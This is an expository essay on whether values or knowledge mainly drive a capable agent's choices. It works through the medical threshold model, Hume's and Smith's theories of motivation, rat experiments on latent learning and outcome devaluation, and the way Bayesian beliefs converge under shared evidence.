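# Values and knowledge as drivers of a capable agent's decisions

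## What it means for values or knowledge to drive a decision

An agent is anything that can choose between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its choices depend on its knowledge and its values. Its knowledge, or beliefs, consists of what it takes to be true and how sure it is of each thing ("belief" is the better word where the content may be false). Its values, which many writers call goals or preferences, are what it ranks as better or worse, regardless of how likely it thinks each thing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says the standard view is that beliefs and desires together completely determine a choice, but notes that not everyone agrees. Even those who agree can ask which of the two influences the choice more.

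The question goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that desires move people to act and beliefs only guide them. Decision theory later represented desires and beliefs separately in mathematical form, and theorists of artificial intelligence adopted this approach. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The question is about capable agents, which reliably reach their goals in many kinds of situations, because the behaviour of an agent that often fails reflects its mistakes as much as its aims.

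### The doctor's threshold

A doctor has no further tests to order and must either treat a patient or send the patient home. She puts the probability that the patient is ill at p. The number c_FP measures how bad she considers treating a healthy patient (a false positive), and c_FN measures how bad she considers sending an ill one home (a false negative). Correct decisions count as zero.

Decision theorists describe her values with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, with her probability for each as its weight. Costs are utilities with the sign turned round, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest expected cost. If she treats, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, and her expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If she withholds treatment,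 it is p × c_FN. She should therefore treat when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a needless treatment are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she treats when illness is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1.

Doctors know this rule as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets it out with four utilities, one for each combination of ill or healthy and treated or untreated. There, c_FN is the benefit of treating an ill patient, and c_FP is the harm of treating a healthy one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same rule to a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, stopping a fraud gains it $20, approving an honest payment earns 2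 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4 per cent, even though a payment at that threshold is almost certainly honest. For a $50 payment the threshold is about 23 per cent. One therefore can't infer from a refusal that the bank believes the payment is fraudulent, or from a prescription that the doctor thinks her patient is ill.

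A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to apply the rule. Two doctors may both think a miss is worse than a needless treatment, but one thinks it twice as bad and the other nine times as bad. At p = 0.3, the first withholds treatment because her threshold is one third, while the second treats because her threshold is one tenth. Decision theorists use gambles to find such numbers. *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action* (Poole and Mackworth, 2026) describes offering the agent a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with some probability and the worst one otherwise. The probability at which the agent's preference flips is the utility of the certain outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. A doctor's ratio can be found in a similar way. If she starts to treat at p = 0.1, she considers a miss nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

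One speaker in *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, an online dialogue about the foundations of agency, objects to this procedure because people infer an agent's values from its choices and then cite those same values to explain the choices. The objection is fair when the explanation stops at a single choice, but it is much weaker when the ratio from one case predicts others. For example, a doctor who is indifferent about treating at a probability of 0.1 today should, with the same stakes, treat next week's patient at 0.15. She may not, so the prediction can be tested.

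### What the costs contain

The two costs depend on the doctor's beliefs as well as her values, so p does not capture all of her knowledge. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Suppose the doctor's final goal is the patient's health. Giving the drug is an instrumental goal, and she will drop it if she learns that the drug does not work, even though she cares about the patient as much as before.

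Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues separate the two ingredients. Their threshold for the probability of disease is

P_t = (RV_H × H_rx) / (RRR × M).

Here M is the risk that the untreated illness leads to a bad outcome, RRR is the share of that risk which treatment removes, and H_rx is the risk of harm from the treatment itself. All three are matters of fact, about which a doctor has beliefs. Only RV_H is a value. It measures how bad the decision-maker considers the treatment's harm relative to the disease's. Suppose M is 50 per cent, RRR is 80 per cent, H_rx is 4 per cent, and the doctor considers the two harms equally bad. The threshold is then 0.04/0.4, or 0.1. It rises to 0.3 if she comes to think the treatment's harm is three times as bad, or if she keeps her values but reads that this harm is three times as common.

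So the doctors in the rest of the example agree on all the medical facts except whether this patient is ill. Any difference in their costs is then a difference in values. Leonard Savage built a comparable separation into his decision theory of 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he divided the world into states, which the agent has beliefs about but cannot control, and outcomes, which it desires or dislikes. He also had to require that learning which state is actual does not change how the agent ranks outcomes. The outcome "I drink lemonade this weekend" fails this requirement because it is better in hot weather than in cold, so the description of the outcome must include the weather. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 has no such division. Belief and desire are still distinct attitudes in his theory, but they apply to the same propositions, so an agent can judge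 both how likely rain is and how welcome it would be.

### Three readings of "main driver"

Suppose two doctors see the same three patients. One doctor considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, while the other considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (threshold 0.5) | withholds | withholds | treats |
| 9-to-1 costs (threshold 0.1) | withholds | treats | treats |

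Along either row, the costs are fixed, so only belief can change the decision. In the middle column, both doctors hold p = 0.3, and their decisions differ only because their costs differ. In the outer columns, the difference in costs has no effect. We therefore can't say whether values or knowledge is the main driver without specifying which agents and situations we are comparing. That question can also mean at least three different things, and arguments for an answer to one often don't support an answer to another.

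The question of what drives a decision may be about which part an agent needs in order to act at all. On this reading, values and knowledge look almost equally necessary. Poole and Mackworth quote the exchange in which Alice asks the Cheshire Cat which way to go, admits that she does not much care where, and is told that it then does not matter. A doctor for whom both errors have zero cost is in Alice's position, since her threshold is 0/0 and she cannot choose by comparing p with it. A doctor with firm values but no view about the patient is also stuck, except in extreme cases. If treatment is harmless, c_FP is zero and she can treat whatever p may be, though she still has to believe that it is harmless. At the other extreme, a doctor who is certain of the illness needs only some positive cost of a miss, however small, to decide to treat. Hume went further than saying that action needs a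 desire. He held that the desire alone supplies the motivation, which the formula cannot confirm or refute because it does not represent motivation.

"Main driver" may instead refer to what explains the differences between agents. Biologists face the same problem when they ask whether genes or soil matter more to the height of plants, because in a uniform field only genes can explain differences in height. The two doctors in the table disagree about a patient only when p lies between 0.1 and 0.5. In a clinic where p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, they disagree about 40 per cent of patients. In a clinic where every case is clear-cut, they may never disagree, even though their values differ just as much.

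Real groups usually differ in both values and knowledge. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, observe that the standard approaches attribute differences in decisions to preferences alone. They studied radiologists, whose rates of pneumonia diagnosis vary widely, and their evidence suggests that much of the variation comes from diagnostic skill.

An experiment can hold one part of a decision constant. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The probability of illness was 50 per cent in every case, and only the balance of benefit and harm varied. In the base case 98 per cent chose to treat, compared with 39 per cent when the harms weighed more heavily. Beliefs about how likely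 the illness was cannot explain that drop. This does not show that values explain it, because the cases gave different facts about treatment, and those facts inform beliefs about its benefits and harms.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that expected utility describes what people do. When calculated from benefits and harms in the medical literature, expected utility favoured treatment even in the high-harm version, but 25 of the 41 participants withheld it. The same kind of formula, using each participant's own ratings of how much they would regret either error, matched 31 of the 41 decisions. These participants seem to follow the rule but weigh the outcomes by their own values. But in another case, a leukaemia patient for whom treatment offered a large benefit at little risk, the published figures matched 36 decisions and the regret ratings only 23. A model that combines intuitive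 and analytical reasoning fit best overall. The sample is small and the patients were imaginary, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that the share of participants who treat falls as the harms grow.

The remaining reading is practical: which part would one change in order to change what the agent does? The rule is easier to use here in the form of odds. The doctor treats when

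[p / (1 − p)] × [c_FN / c_FP] > 1.

At p = 0.3 the odds of illness are 3 to 7, so the doctor who considers a miss and a needless treatment equally bad withholds treatment. To bring her to the point of treating, the left-hand side must grow by a factor of 7/3. A new symptom will do this if it is 7/3 times as likely in the ill as in the healthy, and so will a talk that persuades her that a miss is 7/3 times as bad as a needless treatment. Only the product affects the decision, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out for machine classifiers, so different pairs of belief and value can lead to the same choice.

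Any reason to prefer changing the doctor's beliefs or changing her values must therefore come from outside the formula, from how hard each is to change and who can change it. Someone who wants the doctor to treat can show her more test results, but if the patient is healthy, honest results will tend to move p in the wrong direction. Changing her beliefs works reliably only if the truth supports treatment or the person is willing to deceive her. Her values aren't tied to the patient's condition in this way, so changing them can shift her decisions about ill and healthy patients alike.

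### What knowledge is worth

Decision theory also defines the value of information as the most an agent would give up to have it before deciding. With perfect information, the doctor would know for certain whether the patient is ill and would make no errors, so the value of that information equals the expected loss from her best choice without it.

At p = 0.3, the doctor with c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 9 faces an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for treating and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for withholding treatment. She treats, and perfect knowledge is worth 0.7 to her. Her colleague with c_FP = c_FN = 1 faces expected costs of 0.7 and 0.3, so he withholds treatment, and perfect knowledge is worth 0.3 to him. When both start from the same belief, each doctor's costs determine what the same fact is worth in that doctor's own terms. Each figure is in units of one needless treatment as that doctor sees it, and utilities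 have no natural common scale between people, so we can't conclude that she would be gladder of the news than he would.

In general, the value of perfect knowledge is the smaller of (1 − p) × c_FP and p × c_FN. It is zero when the doctor is already certain and greatest at her threshold, where she is indifferent between treating and not treating. That maximum is 0.9 for the 9-to-1 doctor, at p = 0.1, and 0.5 for her colleague, at p = 0.5. With perfect knowledge, both would treat exactly the patients who are ill, and nobody could tell from their decisions that they weigh the two errors differently.

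Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a test that cannot change the decision is worth nothing to the person deciding. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore uses two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and follows the result only in between.

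Suppose a free and harmless test gives the right answer for 90 per cent of the ill and 90 per cent of the healthy. The test is useful to the doctor who considers both errors equally bad when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and to the 9-to-1 doctor when p is between about 0.01 and 0.5. At p = 0.6, the 9-to-1 doctor would treat whatever the result, because even a negative one would leave a 14 per cent chance of illness, which is above her threshold. The same test is worth 0.3 to her colleague. At p = 0.05, a positive result would raise the chance of illness to about 32 per cent, at which she would treat but he still would not. If each doctor orders only the tests that could change the decision, she will test this patient and he will not. They will then hold different beliefs about the same patient because their values differ.

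## The case that desires move an agent and beliefs only guide it

The doctor's decision rule leaves open Hume's claim that desire alone supplies the motivation to act, so that no belief moves an agent without a desire. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation. Its modern defenders have replaced much of Hume's argument, and they disagree about how much reason can influence what people want.

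### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that reason can trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discover from experience what causes what. Mathematics alone, he argues, never makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic matters to him only because it bears on causes and effects.

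Hume argues that knowledge of causes and effects does not move anyone by itself. The prospect of pleasure or pain makes a person want a thing or shun it, and this feeling spreads to the causes and effects that the person finds by reasoning. Someone who wants to be rid of a headache comes to want the pill that cures it. If she learns that the pill does nothing, she stops wanting it, so her beliefs do affect what she does. But the impulse came from her dislike of the pain. If she didn't mind the headache, knowing that the pill cures it would not make her want the pill. Hume concludes that reason alone can't produce an action.

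He infers that reason can't prevent an action either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, his word for desires and emotions. If reason had such an impulse of its own, it could produce an action when nothing opposed it, and he has just argued that it can't. This argument is behind his most famous line, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions can't be false, so reason can't condemn them. A belief represents something and is false if it represents it wrongly. A passion, he says, represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to some other thing than his height does. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. When a passion is called unreasonable, either it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or the person acting on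 it has chosen means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. Once the person discovers the mistake, the passion readily gives way, as when a man who longs for a fruit learns that it tastes bad.

Hume argues that when people seem to fight their passions with reason, for instance when they keep their temper, one passion is opposing another. Some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are usually calm, and people mistake them for reason because reasoning is calm too. He thinks people show strength of mind when their calm passions prevail over their violent ones.

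A weakness of this reply is that the main evidence for a calm passion is often the action it is supposed to explain, since Hume admits that we know calm passions more by their effects than by any feeling. His argument also relies on a narrow view of reason, in which reason only discovers connections between things. If reason could also discover that something is worth doing, he would need a further argument that this discovery leaves people unmoved. And a desire for a fruit does seem to be about the fruit, in a way that a man's height is not about anything. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis that opposes the Humean theory, says that Hume's arguments are valid but start from premises no contemporary Humean wants to accept.

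### Smith's argument from goals

The philosopher Michael Smith offered a new argument for Hume's conclusion. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, limits the theory to motivating reasons, which explain what someone does, as opposed to normative reasons, which justify it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, illustrates the difference with a man who is standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets out Smith's premises as follows:

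1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

The claim that people who act for reasons have goals is the least disputed of the three, though *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* objects that someone who acts from duty need not be trying to bring about any further state of affairs. The objection works only if a goal has to be a result beyond the action. A woman who keeps a promise for its own sake has, in a wider sense, the goal of keeping it, and *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* accepts that the claim can still hold if "goal" is read in a wider sense like this.

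The phrase about what the world must fit refers to direction of fit, the contrast between beliefs, which should match the world, and desires, which are aimed at changing the world to match them. The idea goes back to a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which Gibbons retells. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective records that purchase as "butter", the mistake is in the record.

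Smith (1988) explains in *Reason and Desire* that when a belief doesn't match the world, that is a reason to change the belief, whereas when a goal doesn't match the world, that is a reason to change the world. A belief is therefore the wrong kind of state to embody a goal. Smith treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Because a desire in this sense doesn't have to feel like anything, his account avoids Hume's difficulty with passions that nobody notices.

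Smith disagrees with Hume about what reasoning can do to desires. He describes a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy it. The man is irrational, even though there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs. Smith concludes that desires, like beliefs, are subject to rational requirements, and he leaves open whether a belief alone can sometimes require a desire. Suppose that a rational person who believes that someone needs help will come to want to help. Smith would say that the belief explains the new desire but isn't a motive for it, just as believing the premises of an argument isn't a motive for believing its conclusion.

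The philosopher Neil Sinhababu thinks this gives up Hume's view. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), he says that if beliefs about reasons can create and remove desires, the passions have become the slaves of reason. He defends a stronger theory, on which reasoning produces a new desire only when it starts from an existing one. The choice between the two versions also affects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because on Smith's version a better reasoner might come to want different things.

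### What direction of fit amounts to

Nobody thinks the world literally has a duty to satisfy people's desires, so Smith needs to say what "must fit" means. His answer, which Gibbons quotes, is that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to make it so. Someone who believes the room is warm gives up the belief on feeling the cold, but someone who wants it to be warm keeps the desire and turns on the heating.

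Gibbons argues that many desires do not behave this way. A fan who hopes that his team won last night stops hoping when he hears on the radio that it lost, and he doesn't try to make it have won. A man who wants to eat soon can't keep trying to once he knows that he won't. He may settle for eating a little later, but beliefs change in the same way, since someone who finds that his wife is not at home may conclude that she will be home soon. These examples concern things that the person can no longer change. Smith's account works better for things that the person can still change, as the cold room shows. Gibbons's more damaging objection is that if the final difference between desires and beliefs is that only desires dispose people to act, then Smith has assumed what he set out to prove.

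The account of belief also has problems. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, imagines a teacher who draws two lines and measures them to make sure they are equally long. She then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer to her, but she still believes the lines are equal. Smith says only that beliefs tend to disappear when perception contradicts them, and a tendency may fail to show itself, just as sugar may fail to dissolve in water that is already full of sugar. Law replies that there is no reason to think the teacher's belief has any such tendency. A Humean could avoid this problem by restricting the test to perceptions that the person trusts. But trusting a perception comes close to believing it, so the test would explain belief partly in terms of belief.

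Law also gives an example of desires that change to fit the facts. The economist Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew health care was less available to them and had become content with less. On this account, their desire for good care disappeared because it did not match the facts, as a false belief is supposed to.

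The alternative is to say how beliefs and desires ought to change. You ought to drop a belief when the evidence is against it, but you need not drop a desire for cake merely because there is no cake. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends an account of this kind after raising problems for Smith's. Law accepts that there is such a difference but denies that it helps the Humean, because one state can be subject to two kinds of norm. Suppose that someone will pay you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage to believe it. Given the evidence, you ought to drop the belief, but given the money, you ought to keep it. If one state can be subject to both norms, then having the direction of fit of a belief does not prevent it from also having that of a desire. The example does not provide a belief that motivates in the way a desire does, because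 believing that pixies are marching does not move anyone to make them march. Law shows that Smith has not ruled out a state that both represents the world and moves the agent, but not that any such state exists.

These difficulties support the broader objection that no single conception of direction of fit can serve all three of Smith's purposes, which are to explain what it is to have a goal, to distinguish desires from beliefs, and to show that no belief could be a goal. The dispositional version suits goals well, since a person with a goal is disposed to pursue it, but it doesn't explain why a belief could not also come with such a disposition. The normative version clearly distinguishes beliefs from desires, but how a state ought to change is a separate question from what moves a person to act. If Smith uses a different version in each premise, his conclusion does not follow.

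Smith replies that a state with both directions of fit is incoherent, because it would have to both disappear and persist when the agent met contrary evidence. Holton answers that this confuses two contents. Someone who judges that racism is wrong believes that it is wrong and is moved to make the world less racist. Evidence that there is plenty of racism gives her no reason to drop the judgement, and she isn't trying to make it true that racism is wrong. Holton thinks Smith can then argue only that we have no reason to believe in such mixed states, because they explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires don't already explain. Whether that is true depends on how well separate beliefs and desires explain what people do.

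### Desire as the best explanation

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) treats the theory as a claim about human psychology and allows that other creatures might act without desires. He says that human action requires a desire, and that no mental state is needed besides that desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

He then describes what desires do besides leading to action. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie on the table and not the wood grain beneath it. He is pleased to hear that he will get some and displeased to hear that he won't, and the sight and smell of the pie make all these effects stronger. His motivation to act increases with the strength of the desire and with how likely he thinks he is to succeed, much as in an expected-utility calculation. Aversions, such as a fear of missing a flight, work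 in the same way but bring anxiety and relief instead of disappointment and delight.

Sinhababu uses this description to address the cases that opponents consider hardest for the theory. Acting from a sense of duty feels different from acting on a desire, and followers of Immanuel Kant have concluded that it has a different source. Sinhababu points out that a person who takes promises seriously feels anxious when she may have to break one, and more so if she has to look the person she promised in the eye. Her attention keeps returning to that person and to possible ways out, and she is relieved if she finds one. These are the marks of an aversion, so an opponent who attributes her motivation to a belief about duty must explain why this belief produces anxiety and relief when most beliefs do not. He could say that beliefs about duty have all these effects by nature, but that would give one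 kind of belief every property of a desire, and the theory that simply calls it a desire has fewer parts.

Sinhababu applies the same reasoning to a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta, a student from a comfortable small town, sees a film about the suffering of textile workers. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to give a few hours a week to a boycott that supports them. Darwall says her wish to help need not have come from any earlier desire. Sinhababu takes her dismay as evidence that she was averse to other people's suffering before she saw the film, because people feel dismay when they learn that something they are averse to has happened.

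That is plausible for a Roberta who reacts as most people would. The case of a person who simply judges that she ought to help, and helps with little feeling, is harder to settle. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, grants that Roberta needs a desire to act but thinks her moral belief may have produced it. Sinhababu's appeal to simplicity is also less decisive than it looks, because although his theory has fewer kinds of motivating state, it requires an earlier desire behind every new one, even when nobody has noticed one.

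Vividness is perhaps the most useful part of Sinhababu's account for the wider question, because it describes one way information can change the force of a desire. He takes an example from Hume, in which the Athenian commander Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. Only Aristides, a trusted man, heard the details, and he told the assembly that the plan would be very advantageous and very unjust. The Athenians unanimously rejected it. Hume did not think this proved an intense love of justice. He thought the citizens might have voted the other way if they had pictured their ships ruling the sea, but they had heard only the general word "advantage". If Hume is right, an observer who knew the citizens' values and which facts they had been told could still misjudge the vote without knowing how those facts had been presented.

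### Whether "desire" covers too much

The philosopher G. F. Schueler imagines trudging off to the last committee meeting of the year and saying to himself, "I have absolutely no desire to go to this meeting." In the everyday sense of "desire", he is probably telling the truth, and people often do things they have no desire to do. In that sense of the word, the Humean theory is false. But philosophers often use "desire" for any state that moves a person to act, and in that sense he must have a desire to go, since he is going. The theory is then true only by definition, and Gibbons bluntly describes this version as the claim that "reasons that involve desires involve desires".

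A Humean can say that Schueler wants to go to the meeting for the sake of something else, such as his standing with his colleagues, and that this desire is stronger than his desire to stay outside in the sun. This kind of explanation is surely often right. But if the only evidence of the stronger desire is that he went, no action could ever be a counterexample to the Humean view.

Smith replies that he defines a desire by its direction of fit, not as whatever moves people. He then makes the further claim that everything that moves people has that direction. So his theory is not empty, but it has all the problems of direction of fit. Sinhababu's defence is better, because he attributes to desires a set of effects that an observer could look for separately. If Schueler dreads his colleagues' disapproval, keeps thinking about it and is relieved when he arrives on time, there is evidence for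 the desire besides the fact that he went. Sinhababu accepts that it would count against the theory if people did not have such experiences.

Sinhababu's rich account of desire is therefore open to counterexamples. Holton describes a man who switches on every radio he finds and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, so if he acts intentionally, he seems to act without desire in Sinhababu's sense. A Humean may answer that compulsive behaviour isn't intentional, though Holton notes that this is controversial. In Holton's other, much more common example, someone who has formed an intention to go running may carry it out after the wish to run has faded. Intentions also seem to be under our control in a way that desires are not. Sinhababu replies that an intention consists of a desire and a belief. A person intends to go to the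 library if he wants to go, believes that a suitable occasion will arise, and has a strong enough desire to set off once he believes that it has. The desire also directs his attention to questions such as which bus to take, which explains why people who intend to do something start to plan it.

Ordinary explanations of action often mention neither beliefs nor desires. In examples that *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* borrows from the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe, "it's raining" is enough to explain why John is carrying an umbrella, and "she's a fire fighter; it's her job" explains why a woman is running towards a burning house better than any statement about what she wants. Smith (2024) replies in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that the rain is in the foreground because John attends to it when he decides, but it moves him only because his desire to stay dry and his belief about umbrellas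 are in the background. If he enjoyed getting wet, the same weather would not lead him to take an umbrella. Smith adds that desires and beliefs also explain the actions of creatures that don't deliberate and so have no considerations in the foreground.

### Experiments on rats

Animals can't report their reasons, so psychologists have to separate what an animal knows from what it wants by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They began this work long before the modern debate about direction of fit.

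In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment on hungry rats in a maze. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* redraws their results for three groups over 22 days. One group always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards. Each rat ran the maze once a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the same data. For the first ten days the third group performed much worse than the group that always found food. On day 12, after a single reward, the third group performed as well as that group, and it continued to do so.

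One meal is too little to teach a rat a whole maze, so Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without a food reward but did not use this knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. It fits Hume's claim that knowing how things are connected does not influence someone who doesn't care about any of them. The unrewarded rats did improve a little, so they may have had some reason to reach the end, such as getting out of the maze.

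All the rats were hungry from the first day, and on day 11 the third group learned that there was food at the end of the maze. The experiment is often cited as if the food had given these rats a desire, but they already wanted food and had lacked a belief about where to find it. Once they had that belief, they could use what they already knew about the maze. The experiment therefore separates learning from performance very well, but it does not show that performance depends more on desire than on belief.

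Outcome devaluation comes closer to changing the desire alone. In Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another without working for it. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an aversion to the other food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

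Leaving out the food was essential to the design. If the lever had still delivered it, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now led to something nasty. Without it, they had to combine their knowledge that the lever produces this food with their new dislike of the food. A rat that pressed only out of habit would have gone on as before. One could still object that the illness changed only the rats' belief about the food's consequences and left their final goal, being well, unchanged. The doctor's costs raised the same difficulty.

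Salt allows a still cleaner test, because experimenters can change an animal's need for it without teaching the animal anything about it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) explains that the appeal of many things depends on the state of the body, so even nasty seawater tastes rewarding to an animal that lacks sodium. The psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used this in an experiment where a lever appeared to signal that a very salty solution was about to enter a rat's mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the craving began.

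Nothing had taught the rats that salt was now good. They knew no more about what the lever meant than they had the day before, but it now attracted them instead of repelling them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes a similar result in rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they became short of sodium, they sought out and drank liquid with that taste, even though it contained no salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) adds that rats that have learned to perform actions for salt do so more when they are short of sodium and less when they have enough.

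Not every desire changes so quickly. In experiments, rats often have to consume a food or drink in a new state of hunger or thirst before its new value affects how hard they work for it. Psychologists call this incentive learning. A rat that has only ever had a certain drink when slightly thirsty may not work harder for it when very thirsty until it has tried the drink in that condition. The bodily need and the knowledge of how to get the drink are still separate, but the desire that connects them can depend partly on what the rat has learned from drinking it.

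In the dispute between Hume and his opponents, these results are strong evidence that what an animal knows and what it wants are different states, because either can change while the other stays the same, and behaviour changes with both. This counts against the view that the distinction is merely a manner of speaking. The results do not show whether a belief could ever move an agent by itself. The beliefs in these experiments were about where food is and what a lever does, and everyone in the debate agrees that such beliefs cannot move an agent without a desire. The disputed beliefs are judgements such as "I ought to keep my promise", and lever experiments cannot show whether a rat makes them. Sinhababu's evidence from anxiety and relief is less exact, but it is about people and remains the better guide to reflective agents.

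### From a need for desire to differences between agents

If the Humeans are right, every action requires a desire, and nearly every action also requires a belief about how to satisfy it. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) allows at most a small exception for simple movements, since a person who wants to move his hand may perhaps do so without any belief about means. Apart from such cases, the theory makes desire and belief equally necessary but gives them different roles. Differences in desire therefore need not explain why one agent acts differently from another. Two doctors who weigh outcomes the same way can still disagree about a patient.

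Sinhababu accepts that a difference in either beliefs or desires can lead people to act very differently, and experiments with rats provide examples of both. On the tenth day in Tolman and Honzik's maze, all the rats were hungry, but some ran better than others because they had found food at the end. Adams and Dickinson's rats had all learned what the lever produced, but they pressed it at different rates because some no longer liked the food.

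Even if desire supplies all the motivation, nearly all the variation in what agents do could therefore come from belief. Hume did not dispute this. In the same paragraph where he denies that reason supplies the impulse, he writes that "according as our reasoning varies, our actions receive a subsequent variation".

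## The case that goals matter more as knowledge grows

Hume's remark that actions vary as reasoning varies applies most obviously to agents who know little. Two lost sailors may row in opposite directions because they have different wrong ideas about where land is. Two skilled navigators with the same charts and instruments will agree on where they are, where the reefs lie and which course is shortest. If they still steer for different ports, it is probably because their goals differ.

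The general argument is that capable agents who see the same evidence come to agree about the facts, including facts about how to reach any given goal. The remaining differences in what they do must then come from their goals. The argument is about why agents act differently, and is consistent with each of them needing knowledge to act. It assumes that evidence makes beliefs converge but does not make goals converge.

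### How shared evidence brings beliefs together

Suppose two people are about to watch a coin whose bias they don't know. One expects mostly tails and the other mostly heads. Statisticians often describe such opinions with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works roughly as if the person had already seen a heads and b tails. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the probability that the person gives to heads on the next flip. The first person starts with Beta(1, 9) and so with a probability of 0.1, and the second starts with Beta(9, 1) and a probability of 0.9. After n flips with k heads, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives each of them the probability

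(a + k) / (a + b + n).

If 1,000 flips produce 600 heads, the first person's probability is 601/1,010, or about 0.595, and the second's is 609/1,010, or about 0.603. The gap after n flips is 8/(10 + n), however the coin lands. It falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.4 after ten flips, about 0.07 after a hundred and about 0.008 after a thousand.

They agree less on other questions, such as whether the coin will land heads more than 59.9 per cent of the time in the long run. The first person puts the chance of that at about 40 per cent and the second at about 60.

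The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two agents watch the same endless stream of data, and whenever the second gives an event zero probability, the first does too. Then the first agent must give probability 1 to the prediction that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all future events, will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in reverse, both agents must give that prediction probability 1. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the agents who will agree as rational and "not too opinionated".

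The theorem needs the condition about zero probabilities because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, gives the example of one agent who is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another who is certain that the figure is 75 per cent. Their probabilities of heads stay 0.45 apart however many flips they see. According to the lecture, the theorem also does not strictly apply to a coin with one fixed bias, since people with Beta priors give zero probability to any exact value of that bias. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers that case.

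The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast convergence. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins for two agents with priors of Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), drawing each coin's bias from the first agent's prior. The largest gap between their probabilities still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. The gap closed most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, which the second agent had almost ruled out.

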